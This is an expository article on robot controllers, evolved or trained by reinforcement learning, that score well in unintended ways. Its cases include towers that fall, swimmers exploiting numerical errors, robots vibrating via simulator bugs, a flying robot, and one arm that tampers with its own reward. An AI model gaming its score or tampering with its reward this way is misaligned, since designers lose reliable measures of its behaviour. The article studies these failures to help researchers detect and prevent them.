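where k sets how sharply the robot corrects its course. The robot has two resting positions, 30 cm to the right and 30 cm to the left. If the light draws it into the right half, it stays there however long the corridor is, although it responds only to its current distance from the walls. A bump of less than 30 cm dies away, but a larger one can push the robot across the midline and make it take the wrong turn. A robot that steered for the midline instead would lose the information, because its offset would shrink from 30 cm to 1.5 cm within a time of 3/k.

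Cognitive offloading is storing information in one's surroundings, or in one's position relative to them. Carvalho and Nolfi's everyday example is crossing two fingers as a reminder to do something.

### A maze with two turns

Carvalho and Nolfi wanted a task that a reactive robot could not solve perfectly, so they simulated a maze with two junctions in a row and four possible destinations. The first corridor was about 4.5 m long and contained two green signals, each on the left or the right. The side of each signal showed which way to turn at the corresponding junction. The robot was 17 cm across, and its starting position, its heading and the corridor lengths varied from trial to trial. The closer it finished to the correct destination, the higher it scored.

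The researchers evolved three kinds of network, ten times each. The first connected the sensors directly to the wheels, so it was reactive. The second added six internal neurons whose activity persisted over time, and the third also had feedback connections among those neurons.

| Network | Correct destination, best robot | After someone moves the robot onto the path to another destination |
|---|---|---|
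| Reactive | 71.7% | Nearly always goes to the new destination |
| With persistent neurons | 92.8% | Nearly always goes to the new destination |
| With persistent neurons and feedback | 96.3% | Returns to the original destination in 60% of cases |

Guessing would give 25 per cent. The table shows only the best robot of each kind. Across all ten runs, the three networks did not differ significantly, and most runs ended well short of a perfect score.

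The best reactive robot used its position in the corridor to store both turns. After two signals on the right, it ended up near the right wall, turned right at the first junction, came out on the right side of the next corridor and turned right again. After a signal on the right and then one on the left, it ended up near the middle. It still turned right at the first junction, but came out on the left side of the next corridor because it had started the turn from the middle, and then turned left. Most of its errors came when the signals were left and then right, and it turned left twice in 46.7 per cent of those trials.

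Carvalho and Nolfi could predict the robot's destination with 84 per cent accuracy from its position and heading 40 cm before the first junction. That alone does not show that the position carried the information, because a robot that remembered the signals might also drift towards its next turn.

Moving the robot mid-trial without changing the activity of its neurons tests whether its position or its neurons hold the information. The robot should go wherever its new position leads if the information is in its position, but find its way back to the original route if the information is in its neurons. The reactive robot and the one with persistent neurons but no feedback went where the new position led in 98 per cent of cases. This result also makes it unlikely that the robots were just turning towards the blue cylinder that marked the destination, which their cameras could detect.

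The robot with persistent neurons but no feedback had the means to remember the signals, but it too kept track of the destination through its position. It scored 21 percentage points more than the reactive robot because its internal neurons helped in ways other than remembering the signals. For instance, they helped it approach the signals from a more consistent position. One metre before the signals, the variance of its sideways position was about a third of the reactive robot's.

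Only the robot with feedback showed clear evidence of remembering its route, and its memory was short. When Carvalho and Nolfi moved it and held it still for one second, it recovered in 20 per cent of cases. When they held it for three seconds, it never recovered. Resetting the robot's neurons without moving it would show how much it relied on them in an ordinary trial.

### Does offloading get in the way of memory?

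Some researchers had argued that reactive solutions prevent memory from evolving, because they score well enough that small steps towards memory bring no advantage. Carvalho and Nolfi tested this by making offloading difficult. In one experiment they narrowed the corridors to 29 cm, which left the robot only 6 cm on either side. In another they kept the wide corridors but jolted the robot 3 to 9 cm sideways about three times a second on average, and changed its heading.

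Neither the narrow maze nor the jolts produced good memory. In the narrow maze, most of the evolved robots could reach only one of the four destinations, so they succeeded in about a quarter of the trials. Two robots with feedback reached three destinations. Jolting the robots in every trial lowered the success rates of all three networks, even when Carvalho and Nolfi tested the evolved robots without jolts.

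Jolting the robots in only half the trials worked much better. The best robot from that experiment usually got back to its original route after being moved, even when held still for three seconds. It still used its position as memory, but it also kept a record of its route in its neurons.

Carvalho and Nolfi conclude that offloading promotes memory. Their experiments are good evidence that removing offloading is not enough to produce memory, but weaker evidence that offloading leads to it. If robots benefit from evolving offloading first, 2,000 generations without jolts should have prepared them for the next 2,000 with jolts. These robots did not do significantly better than robots jolted throughout, although ten runs of each may be too few to detect a modest difference. In the best run with jolts in half the trials, the robots could navigate normally before they could recover from being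 moved, but this is only one run.

Carvalho and Nolfi also suggest why every successful robot used offloading. A robot that begins to move towards the correct side shortly before a junction turns more smoothly and scores higher. Selection then favours starting this movement earlier and earlier, until the robot starts it as soon as it detects the signal, leaving no delay during which it would have to remember the signal.

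Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo (2005), in *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?*, gave a simulated agent a reactive controller and two tasks that seem to require internal state. The agent had to tell objects apart in one task and orient itself by sight with inverted sensors in the other. The second seems to require memory because an agent that has to cope with both normal and inverted sensors may need to make opposite movements in response to the same reading. Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo explained the agent's performance by its interaction with its surroundings over time, as its recent movements affected what it sensed next and therefore how it responded. Using a reactive controller rules out internal memory, so any effect of the past must come through the agent's body and surroundings.

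### Food and poison in a fixed order

The robots in the two-turn maze could use its wide corridors as memory. In an experiment on learning, the networks exploited a regularity in the order of events. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill as it learns a new one. Their simulated organisms had to learn from experience which foods were nutritious and which were poisonous. The experimenters reassigned the foods at random for each lifetime, so evolution could not build the answers into the networks.

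Lehman and colleagues report that, at first, some networks scored highly although they had almost no connections or internal neurons and ignored most of their sensory input, including information about which food was in front of them. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so the networks only had to reverse their most recent result.

In one version of the trick, the organism eats each item unless the last one brought a reward. If the first item is food, the organism never makes a mistake, because it eats the food, skips the poison that follows and eats the next food. If the first item is poison, eating it is the organism's only mistake. The organism responds to its experience but learns nothing about any particular food.

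The published experiment removed the exploit by presenting two nutritious and two poisonous items each day in random order. Across the six possible orders, the same trick gives the right choice 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for eating everything or nothing. Disconnecting the inputs that identify the food would also distinguish the two explanations, since a network that had learned which foods were poisonous would do much worse, while one that relied on alternation would do as well as before.

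Even with random ordering, a high score doesn't show that a network remembers what it learned earlier. In the published experiment, two seasons with different foods alternated over three simulated years. An organism could either remember the summer foods through the winter or forget them and quickly relearn them.

Ellefsen and colleagues compared networks selected only for their score with networks also selected for having few connections. The sparser networks were more modular, meaning that their neurons formed more separate clusters, and their median score was 0.94, against 0.78 for the others. To test whether better retention explained the higher score, they evolved new networks under forced forgetting, resetting the learnable weights to random values at every change of season.

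With forced forgetting, both groups scored 0.91. The sparser networks lost their advantage, which supports the claim that it depended on retention. But the score depends little on remembering, since networks that forgot everything they had learned when each season ended scored only 0.03 less than the best group did without forced forgetting. Forced forgetting even improved the networks selected for score alone, probably because it removed interference between the two sets of foods.

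Measuring retention directly has a similar weakness, because a network that never learns has nothing to forget and so appears to retain everything. Many of the networks selected for score alone failed to learn the foods of at least one season, so Ellefsen and colleagues measured forgetting only in the better half of the runs from each group.

### Learning without changing any weights

Ellefsen and colleagues' networks learned by changing their connection weights, as most artificial neural networks do. In *Sequential Behavior and Learning in Evolved Dynamical Neural Networks*, Yamauchi and Beer (1994) evolved CTRNNs that appeared to learn although they had no rule for changing their weights. The networks came to produce one of several output sequences, depending on the reinforcement they received. Because the weights stayed fixed, the effects of past reinforcement could persist only in the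 activity of the neurons.

A single neuron can show how this works. Take the CTRNN equation from the first section, with a gain of 1, a bias of −5 and one connection of strength 10 from the neuron to itself:

τ ds/dt = −s + 10σ(s − 5) + I

With no input, the neuron's activity s can rest at about 0.07, where the neuron hardly excites itself and stays off, or at about 9.93, where its own feedback keeps it on. An input of I = 6 that lasts a little longer than the time constant τ pushes s past 5. The activity then climbs to the higher value and stays there after the input ends. If the input is a reward and the neuron influences which way a robot turns, one reward can change the robot's behaviour on every later trial, even though the connection strength stays at 10.

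Resetting the neurons' activity after training, without changing the weights, distinguishes this kind of learning from learning by weight change. The reset erases what the network learned through activity but not what it stored in its weights. Freezing the weights before training prevents learning by weight change but doesn't affect learning in a network like Yamauchi and Beer's.

What looks like learning could still come from the robot's position, so the experimenter also has to return it to the same starting position and heading before each trial. Carvalho and Nolfi describe a related study by Blynel and Floreano, who evolved CTRNNs for mazes in which the destination stayed the same over several trials. The robots learned where to go in a maze with one junction but not in a maze with two.

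Whether this counts as learning depends partly on the definition. The behaviour changes usefully with experience, which is what many people mean by the word, but the connections in these networks do not change. A rising score therefore does not by itself show that a network's connections have changed.

### A program that counted its steps

In the cases so far, the controller had less memory than its score suggested, or kept it somewhere unexpected. Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues found the opposite in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (2013). They evolved digital organisms, self-replicating computer programs that mutate and compete for space, in a software world called Avida. Organisms that followed a trail of food across a grid ran faster, so they copied themselves sooner.

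An organism could sense only the cell it was in. The cell's contents indicated whether to go straight, turn left or turn right, or whether the organism had left the trail. Nothing marked the last cell, so Grabowski and colleagues thought that the best organism would follow the trail, take one step beyond the end, detect the empty cell and stop. The reward doubled with each new cell on the trail and halved with each step off it, including that final step.

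Organisms in several populations evolved this strategy. But in one of 50 populations, an organism collected the full reward on some trails without stepping into an empty cell. It counted its steps and turned back at a particular distance.

Lengthening the trail tests whether the organism counts or senses the end in some unnoticed way. An organism that counted would turn back early instead of continuing to the new end. The organism did so on a lengthened trail with right turns. The experimenters then followed its program instruction by instruction to find out how the counter worked.

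In the original results, the organism avoided taking one step too many only on trails with right turns, where it doubled back after counting. On trails with left turns, it took the extra step, as the experimenters had expected. Lehman and colleagues' retelling instead describes a perfect score, with the organism stopping exactly at the end of the trail.

Grabowski and colleagues used only four trails, two with right turns and two with left turns, so selection over thousands of generations could fit the program to the length of a trail, even though each organism followed only one trail in its life. As they noted, an organism couldn't sense the end of a trail without passing it. The organism needed memory to count its steps, but the count was useful only because the same trails recurred, much as alternation had been useful to Ellefsen and colleagues' networks. Trails of random length would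 presumably have removed the advantage.

The organism also did badly on trails it had not evolved with. On one with left turns, it went the wrong way at the first turn and never copied itself. On a long one with right turns, it reached the end and took one step beyond it, but failed to copy itself.

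## Simulated bodies that fall, vibrate or defeat a disabled joint

The step-counting organism had a position on a grid but no body. When a controller has to move a body with weight, gravity and inertia can produce much of the movement, and so can errors in the program that simulates them. The video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) showed simulated creatures whose bodies had evolved along with their controllers. The creatures consisted of rigid blocks connected by joints, and a small neural network set the forces at the joints. The genotype determined the network and the size and arrangement of the blocks. In each generation, several hundred creatures attempted a task such as swimming, walking or jumping.

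### Creatures that fell instead of walking

To evolve walking, Sims scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, recall that he hoped for limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, some with an added somersault.

A uniform tower 10 m high has its centre of mass 5 m above the ground. If it tips over and its base doesn't slip, the centre of mass ends up 5 m to one side. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of 0.5 m per second without taking a step. If the score is average speed, a tower of height H scores H/20, so doubling the height doubles the score. A 10 m tower that starts with a lean of 5 degrees hits the ground after about three seconds, well within the ten.

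A somersault can also help the creature travel further from the same fall. The tower's centre of mass moves sideways fastest, at about 3.3 m per second, when the tower leans 48 degrees from the vertical, and this sideways speed drops to zero by the time the tower lies flat. A creature that rolls over its far end can keep some of that speed.

Height was also much easier to evolve than a gait. A mutation that lengthens one block of a falling creature raises its score immediately, even if the network does nothing. A walking creature has to move several joints in the right order, and a half-formed gait may score almost nothing.

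Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. Without friction, the ground can't push a creature sideways, so falling during this period gives it no horizontal speed.

Settling removes the energy of creatures that can't stand up, but a tower with a broad enough base stays upright. If the base of the 10 m tower is 1 m wide, the creature has to raise its centre of mass by only 2.5 cm to tip over, and it then gains the energy of the whole fall. In contests between two creatures for a cube, Sims took the further precaution of starting each creature behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so taller creatures had to start further back. In the swimming task, he gave more weight to speed late in the trial, which reduced the benefit of a single push at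 the start. The same weighting would lower the score of a tower that falls within the first few seconds and then lies still.

### Two scores for jumping

Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures in a different simulator to jump as high as possible. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of mass reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, and occasionally a tall tower that didn't move. If a 15 cm creature's centre of mass is halfway up its body, a 7 cm jump raises the centre of mass to 14.5 cm. A uniform tower 29 cm tall would get the same score by standing still.

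Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start, so a motionless tower got nothing. But some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times as much as the earlier jumpers. When Krcah watched them, he found that they were falling rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot up.

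Such a creature probably has most of its weight in its head, so its foot can rise while the creature as a whole falls. Turning a pole upside down lifts its foot by roughly the pole's length, so a pole of about 70 cm would score ten times as much as a 7 cm jump.

Sims had used a slightly different score, the greatest height of the creature's lowest part. If the program takes this to mean whichever part is lowest at each moment, neither of Krcah's unwanted solutions does well:

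| Behaviour | Height of centre of mass | Height of the block that started lowest | Height of whichever block is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 15 cm creature jumps 7 cm | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| A 1 m tower stands still | 50 cm | 0 | 0 |
| A 70 cm pole with a heavy head turns upside down | Up to 70 cm | About 70 cm | Only the gap beneath the whole body while it is in the air |

The heights are partly invented, but they show how much depends on a detail of the program. "The height of the lowest part" could describe either of the last two columns. Lehman and colleagues don't report whether Krcah tried a third score.

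### Energy from numerical errors

The falling and somersaulting creatures obeyed the simulated physics, and nothing suggests that the physics was wrong. Other creatures gained energy from mistakes in the simulation.

A physics simulator calculates movement in short steps. Sims's simulator at first used the Euler method, which assumes that speed and acceleration stay constant during each step. Take a body part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring. If x is its position, v its speed, h the length of a step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second, the method gives

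new x = x + h·v

new v = v − h·ω²·x

The energy of the swing is proportional to v² + ω²x². Substituting the new values shows that each step multiplies this energy by 1 + h²ω², so the swing gains energy that has no physical source. With a step of a thousandth of a second, the energy of a part that swings once a second grows by about 4 per cent in a second, which a little water resistance would cancel. If the part swings ten times a second, its energy grows more than fiftyfold in the same time.

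Lehman and colleagues report that some of the swimming creatures exploited errors of this kind, twitching small body parts quickly to swim at unrealistic speeds. The formula for a free swing doesn't apply exactly, because joint forces drove the twitching, but it explains why slow swimmers gained much less from the error. Sims's finished simulator used a more accurate method that estimated its own error and adjusted the step length.

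The jumping creatures exploited a different bug. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air. A real animal can't do this because the two parts push on each other equally in opposite directions, which leaves its centre of mass where it was. After Sims corrected both errors, the creatures evolved ways of moving that didn't break the laws of physics. The video also includes outtakes of what Sims calls "unexpected methods of cheating".

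Later researchers could use ready-made physics software, but it had faults too. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which describes several attempts to repeat the work with virtual creatures on ordinary PCs, warns of them. Physics bugs also affected the video game NERO, in which players train evolving robots. During its development, players put up walls so that the robots would learn to go round them, but the robots learned to walk up the walls with a wiggle that triggered a little-known bug. After the developers fixed it, the robots went back to walking round.

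### Soft robots that sank into the floor

In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved robots made of soft cubes, up to 1,000 in the standard version. The robots had no sensors and no control network. Two kinds of muscle cube swelled and shrank in a fixed rhythm, one expanding while the other contracted. Two other kinds, one soft and one stiff, did not move on their own. A robot's gait therefore depended entirely on its shape and on where each material was.

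Each robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles. Each version of the experiment had 35 runs of 1,000 generations, with 30 robots in each generation. The robots evolved gaits that resembled galloping or an inchworm's crawl. Cheney and colleagues also asked several scientists to design fast robots by hand from the same materials. None of their designs scored higher than the evolved robots, though too few people took part for a statistical comparison.

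Lehman and colleagues, who include all four of the paper's authors, describe an exploit in the same line of work that the paper doesn't mention. To save computing time, the simulator used long time steps for robots with few cubes and short ones for robots with many, on the assumption that robots with more cubes were less stable. Evolution then produced robots with only a few cubes. During one long step, a cube at the bottom could sink into the floor before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the cube back up, and repeated pushes made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

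Suppose the simulator pushes the cube out of the floor like a spring of stiffness k. A cube moving down at speed v can sink up to v·h during a time step of length h, before the spring starts to slow it. The spring then gives the cube up to ½k(v·h)² of energy on the way out. On a real springy floor, the cube would have lost the same amount on the way in. Making the time step ten times longer multiplies the energy gained by a hundred.

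Unusually, the robot's body affected the accuracy of the simulation in this exploit. A mutation that removed cubes both changed the robot and made the simulated physics less accurate, and selection could act on the two effects together. A designer who tested the simulator only with large robots might never have seen the problem.

The researchers made three repairs. They increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed the calculation of the step length so that cubes sank in less. (One of the gaits in the 2013 paper has the name "Jitter", but it belongs to long robots that bounce a large rear section up and down, so it isn't evidence of the same exploit.)

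### A flying robot with a normal fitness curve

Researchers still find simulator exploits. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a post from the University of Tsukuba, describes one that a supervisor found in a student's work that spring. The student wanted to make evolved soft robots more reliable by using island models, in which several populations evolve side by side. The supervisor first asked the student to try a simple task with a standard genetic algorithm.

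The student sent back a graph of the best robot's fitness in each generation. Fitness started low, rose and levelled off at a higher value, as expected from a search that was working well. But the supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed that the robot had used a bug in the physics simulation to fly away.

The post doesn't identify the simulator, the score or the bug, so readers can't tell how the robot flew or what would stop it. It does show how little a fitness curve reveals about a robot's behaviour. Krcah's tenfold improvement was large enough to look suspicious, but this curve looked normal. *EC surprising us again* recommends that researchers look at the solutions as well as the numbers, and adds that this is easier with robots than with problems that have no natural visual form.

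### A six-legged robot that walked on its elbows

Some surprises in a simulator don't depend on a bug. Lehman and colleagues describe work by Antoine Cully and colleagues, who wanted a six-legged robot to recover within two minutes from damage such as a broken leg. For this they needed a large collection of different gaits, which they evolved in simulation with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution it finds for every combination of chosen features.

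1. The experimenter chooses the features and divides each into ranges. Every combination of ranges is a cell in a table.
2. The computer tests some random controllers and puts each into the cell that matches its behaviour.
3. It copies a controller from one of the occupied cells, changes the copy at random and tests it.
4. The copy goes into the cell that matches its own behaviour if that cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the controller already there.
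5. The computer repeats steps 3 and 4 many times.

Cully's team described each gait by the fraction of time that each of the robot's six feet touched the ground, and scored it on speed. Dividing each fraction into five ranges, for example, gives a table of 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The team thought it would be impossible to fill the cell for robots whose feet never touched the ground.

MAP-Elites found a walking gait that registered no foot contact. The video showed the robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The robot started upright, but the measurement excluded the first few tenths of a second to cover only the regular gait, so the robot had time to turn over before foot contact counted.

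A search that selected only for speed might well have discarded this gait, because an elbow-walker would have to compete with robots that walk on their feet. In MAP-Elites, it competes only with other robots in its own cell. Even a robot that fell on its back and shuffled a few centimetres could have entered the empty cell, and later mutated copies could then have improved on it.

The team's prediction failed because they treated foot contact as a measure of leg use. The two usually go together, but a robot can also use its legs by walking on its elbows. The gait met the formal requirement while obeying the simulated physics, and it also served the experiment's aim of collecting many ways of walking.

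### Arms with a disabled gripper and a dead motor

MAP-Elites also produced a surprise in an experiment with a robot arm and a small box on a table. The experimenters wanted to collect controllers that moved the box to as many different places as possible. With a working gripper, the arm could grasp the box and even throw it into a basket. The experimenters then disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and expected that the arm could only push the box around clumsily.

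The arm picked up the box anyway. It pushed the box towards its base, moved the closed gripper close to the base too, and then swept the gripper fast across the table. The impact forced the fingers apart, and they gripped the box. The arm could then carry it to a wide range of places.

With the gripper disabled, the controller could no longer command the fingers, but they could still move if something pushed them hard enough. The arm's other motors pressed the gripper against the box, which wedged the fingers open. An engineer who considers only the gripper when thinking about gripping could easily overlook this.

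David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen had met a similar case in 1996, when they evolved neural networks to move a simulated arm to a target in mid-air. After a change to the simulator, the search took five times as long. The controllers still succeeded, so the researchers watched the arm and discovered that its main motor no longer worked. The arm couldn't turn directly towards distant targets, so it slowly moved its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, which turned the entire arm towards the target. It repeated this until it reached the target.

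Inertia alone wouldn't explain the progress, because if the dead joint turned without friction, the elbow's return would undo whatever its movement in the other direction had done. Friction can prevent this if it holds the joint still until the turning force exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 newton metres. Moving the elbow slowly might put 0.5 newton metres on the joint, too little to turn it. Stopping a fast forearm suddenly might put 15 on it, turning the whole arm in the direction the forearm was moving. The start of the whip pushes the other way, so the arm makes progress only if the stop is more abrupt than the start. The figures are invented, and Lehman and colleagues don't describe how the simulator treated friction.

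They list both arms among the cases of evolution exposing bugs. The dead motor was an error, but it made the task harder, whereas the twitching swimmers succeeded only because of an error. The arm would also have reached its targets if somebody had switched the motor off on purpose, as the experimenters did with the gripper.

### Which behaviours would work on a real machine

None of the accounts of these cases reports transferring the behaviour from a simulator to a real machine, so the table is based on the physics of each case.

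| Behaviour | What moves the body | On a real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Falling over | Gravity, after the experimenter has stood the body upright | Works once per trial |
| Swinging the foot up in a head-first fall | A kick and gravity | Probably works if the body survives the landing |
| Twitching through water | An error in the calculation of movement | Loses its free energy |
| Jumping by knocking body parts together | An error in the collision code | Fails |
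| Vibrating across the floor | The simulator's correction after a cube sinks in | Loses its free energy |
| Flying away | An unspecified bug | Presumably fails |
| Walking on elbows | The leg motors | Plausible if the elbows grip the ground |
| Forcing the gripper open | The arm's other motors | Works if the fingers give way without breaking |
| Turning by whipping the elbow | The elbow motor, probably with friction in the dead joint | Works if the dead joint can still turn |

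Real towers also fall over, and a real pole can end upside down, so a hardware test would not rule out either behaviour. Only a better scoring rule or a different start to the trial could. Krcah's motionless tower would pass a hardware test most easily, because it only has to stand still.

For the two arms, the answer depends on how the part has failed. A finger or joint that has only lost power may still move when pushed, but one with a brake or stiff gears may not. A simulator that models every failure as a motor that produces no force treats these cases the same. Sweeping hard against a box might also damage a real gripper, and the experiment's score did not account for damage.

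Cheney and colleagues describe an earlier evolved soft robot that Hiller and Lipson built from real material, which is some evidence that the method can carry over to hardware. It ran in a pressure chamber, where rhythmic changes in pressure made its muscles swell and shrink by 20 per cent. The elbow-walker would have been easier to test on hardware, because Cully's team had a physical six-legged robot. After damage, that robot tested promising gaits from the simulated collection in the real world before it settled on one, so a gait that worked only in the simulator would have turned out to be slow.

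## Robot controllers trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards written by people or language models

Evolution produced almost all the controllers described so far, including those that scored highly by falling, vibrating or flying. Much of the current work on legged robots instead uses reinforcement learning, which needs no generations or crossover. Unintended solutions should be rare in this work if they depend on evolution, but they should also appear here if they come from optimising a score while the robot's actions change what it senses next.

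Reinforcement learning adjusts one controller, usually called a policy, as it acts. The robot receives a reward after every step, and many methods also learn to predict how much reward usually follows from each situation. The algorithm makes an action more likely in similar situations if it leads to more reward than predicted, and less likely if it leads to less. The difference between the actual and predicted reward is called the advantage. If the two-wheeled robot drives well for a minute but hits a wall once, evolution keeps or discards the whole controller based on its total score, while reinforcement learning can reinforce most of what the robot did and discourage the command that led to the collision.

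### The same walkers under both methods

Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trained the same simulated walkers with evolution and with reinforcement learning. For evolution they used OpenAI-ES, which makes many slightly altered copies of a network, scores each copy on its total reward, and shifts the network's parameters towards the alterations that scored well. For reinforcement learning they mainly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely but limits how far the policy can change in one update. They chose this pair because the algorithms are otherwise similar.

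To help the robot learn, designers often add a bonus for staying upright to the reward for walking. Milano and Nolfi trained a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker with and without this bonus, ten times per condition. They also tried two other reinforcement learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC.

| Algorithm | Without the upright bonus | With the upright bonus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-ES | Walks | Stands still |
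| PPO | Falls after a few steps | Does better |
| TD3 | Fails with the walker and in some runs with the hopper | Does better |
| SAC | Walks in most runs | Similar on average, with less spread between runs |

Standing still can earn more reward than walking badly. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 1 point per time step for staying upright, and a trial lasts 1,000 steps. A robot that stands still earns 1,000 points. A clumsy walker that earns an extra half point per step for its speed but falls after 200 steps earns 300. A good walker might earn 2,000, but the search has to go through clumsy walkers before it finds one.

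The totals are the same for PPO, so the difference must lie in how it searches. Evolution varies the network's parameters and runs each copy with little or no randomness in its actions, while PPO adds noise to the actions, and this noise is strong at the start of training. Milano and Nolfi think the noise probably explains why PPO needs the bonus, since the robot has to learn to walk while random commands disturb it. The noise may also make standing still harder, because the random commands keep moving the robot. Milano and Nolfi argue more generally that evolution can find very simple solutions that PPO can't use, although they demonstrated this with two video games and not with the walkers.

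Adding the same kind of strong action noise to OpenAI-ES lowered its performance on all three bodies tested, but very weak noise improved it on two of them. The test didn't show whether noise would have stopped the robots from standing still.

The advantage also removes some of the effect of luck. In a simulated volleyball game, the direction of the serve strongly affected an untrained player's score. PPO could allow for this by predicting a lower reward after a difficult serve, and it learned quickly. OpenAI-ES failed until Milano and Nolfi served the balls in mirrored pairs, so that both sides got equally hard serves.

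Other comparisons also found that neither method is better overall. Milano and Nolfi report that Zhang and Zaiane (2017), in *Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Methods in Continuous Control*, found that each did better on some problems. Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019), in *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, wrote new rewards that suited evolution. Robots trained with PPO mostly did badly on those, just as the evolved robots had done badly on the rewards tuned for reinforcement learning. A designer who has learned which rewards are safe with one method may therefore misjudge which are safe with the other.

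A deliberately planted loophole gives more direct evidence that reinforcement learning exploits a faulty score. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this with a simulated arm that had to reach a target. In one region, the arm could tamper with its own reward, as if by holding down a button. According to the paper, random movements were very unlikely to reveal the trick, but the learning algorithm TD3 consistently found it once an episode happened to place the target inside the region, because reaching for the target took the arm there.

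### Evolving the reward instead of the controller

Reinforcement learning still needs somebody to write the reward. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes earlier uses of evolution for this, such as setting the parameters of a reward for a group of robots. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the whole reward as program code.

1. A person describes the task in words and supplies the code of the simulated environment, along with a fitness function that measures success.
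2. The language model, GPT-4, writes 16 different reward functions.
3. The computer trains a policy on each one with PPO and scores the trained policies with the fitness function.
4. It gives the language model the best reward function and a summary of how each reward term changed during training.
5. The language model writes 16 new variations on that function, and the process repeats.

Each task had five runs of five rounds, so the search tried about 400 reward functions per task. Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83 per cent of the 29 simulated tasks, which involved ten kinds of robot. Leaving the details of the reward terms out of the summary in step 4 lowered the average score on one group of tasks by 28.6 per cent.

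This is evolutionary search with reinforcement learning inside it. Selection acts on the reward functions, and a person still supplies the fitness function. If a policy can get a high fitness score in an unwanted way, the search will favour rewards that teach the policy to do so.

An experiment by Ma and colleagues shows how hard it can be to rule out unwanted behaviour. The task was to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible. After each round of training, a person watched the robot and told the language model in words what to change.

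| Round | Main changes to the reward | What the person saw or asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewards forward speed; penalises energy use, joints at their limits and falling | The robot moves in forward squat jumps |
| 2 | Rewards a difference between the legs and an upright torso; penalises feet off the ground | The legs alternate, but the torso is very low, like a duck's walk |
| 3 | Doubles the reward for an upright torso; rewards height and penalises a low torso | The robot hops on one foot |
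| 4 | Penalises unequal use of the legs and fast rotation, but drops the terms for height | The person asks for the low-torso penalty back |
| 5 | Restores that penalty | A safer and more stable gait |

The code helps explain these results. The upright term in round 2 measures how far the torso tilts, so a robot can squat deeply and still earn it. The alternating-legs term is the absolute difference between two readings that the code uses as leg positions. A robot could earn this term at every step by always holding one leg up, but would lose it each time its legs passed each other if it alternated them.

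The penalty for jumping contains an error. As printed, the code counts the feet off the ground across all the simulated robots and subtracts that total from every robot's reward. At any moment, a hopping robot therefore loses the same amount as a robot with both feet on the ground. A correct version would have penalized running as well as jumping, because running includes moments when both feet are in the air.

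Ma and colleagues showed videos of two robots to 20 people not involved in the work. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments, although it ran slightly more slowly and scored lower on the fitness function than the one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward.

### From a high simulated score to a real robot

The first version of Eureka worked almost entirely in simulation. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) tried Eureka's rewards on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. They trained the policies in the Isaac Gym simulator to walk at 2 metres per second, then tested them on a 5-metre track.

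The DrEureka paper predicts that Eureka's search would select against safety terms in the reward. A policy can often get a higher simulated score by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally, so a reward that penalises high motor force would tend to lose to one that doesn't. DrEureka therefore instructs the language model to consider stability, smoothness and other desirable features. It also has the language model set the ranges for domain randomisation, which varies the simulated physics during training.

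| Reward | Simulated physics | Speed on the real robot (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, without the safety instruction | Fixed | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka, with the safety instruction | Fixed | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka, with the safety instruction | Varied, average of 16 settings | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Written by people | Varied, settings chosen by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |

The first two rows suggest that the reward made most of the difference, since neither policy had trained with varied physics. It is unclear, though, why the first policy failed on hardware. It may have exploited the simulator, or it may have been able to cope only with the exact conditions it had trained in.

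The safety instruction was not enough by itself either. Ma and colleagues trained 16 policies on the same safety-conscious reward, but let the language model choose the range of physics without first testing which values the policy could handle. Fifteen of the 16 moved in a jerky and dangerous way, and many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection.

In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent improved a four-legged robot's walking by transferring and tuning reward terms it found in published code, instead of writing a reward from scratch.

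### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Reports of unintended behaviour in recent robot policies are easy to find, but most give little detail. Many are a sentence or two in a paper about something else, explaining why the reward has a certain term. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), for example, describes a four-legged robot trained in the Isaac Sim simulator. In earlier attempts, its joints hit their limits for single time steps, and its lower legs scraped the ground when it walked backwards. To fix this, the reward was changed to penalise both.

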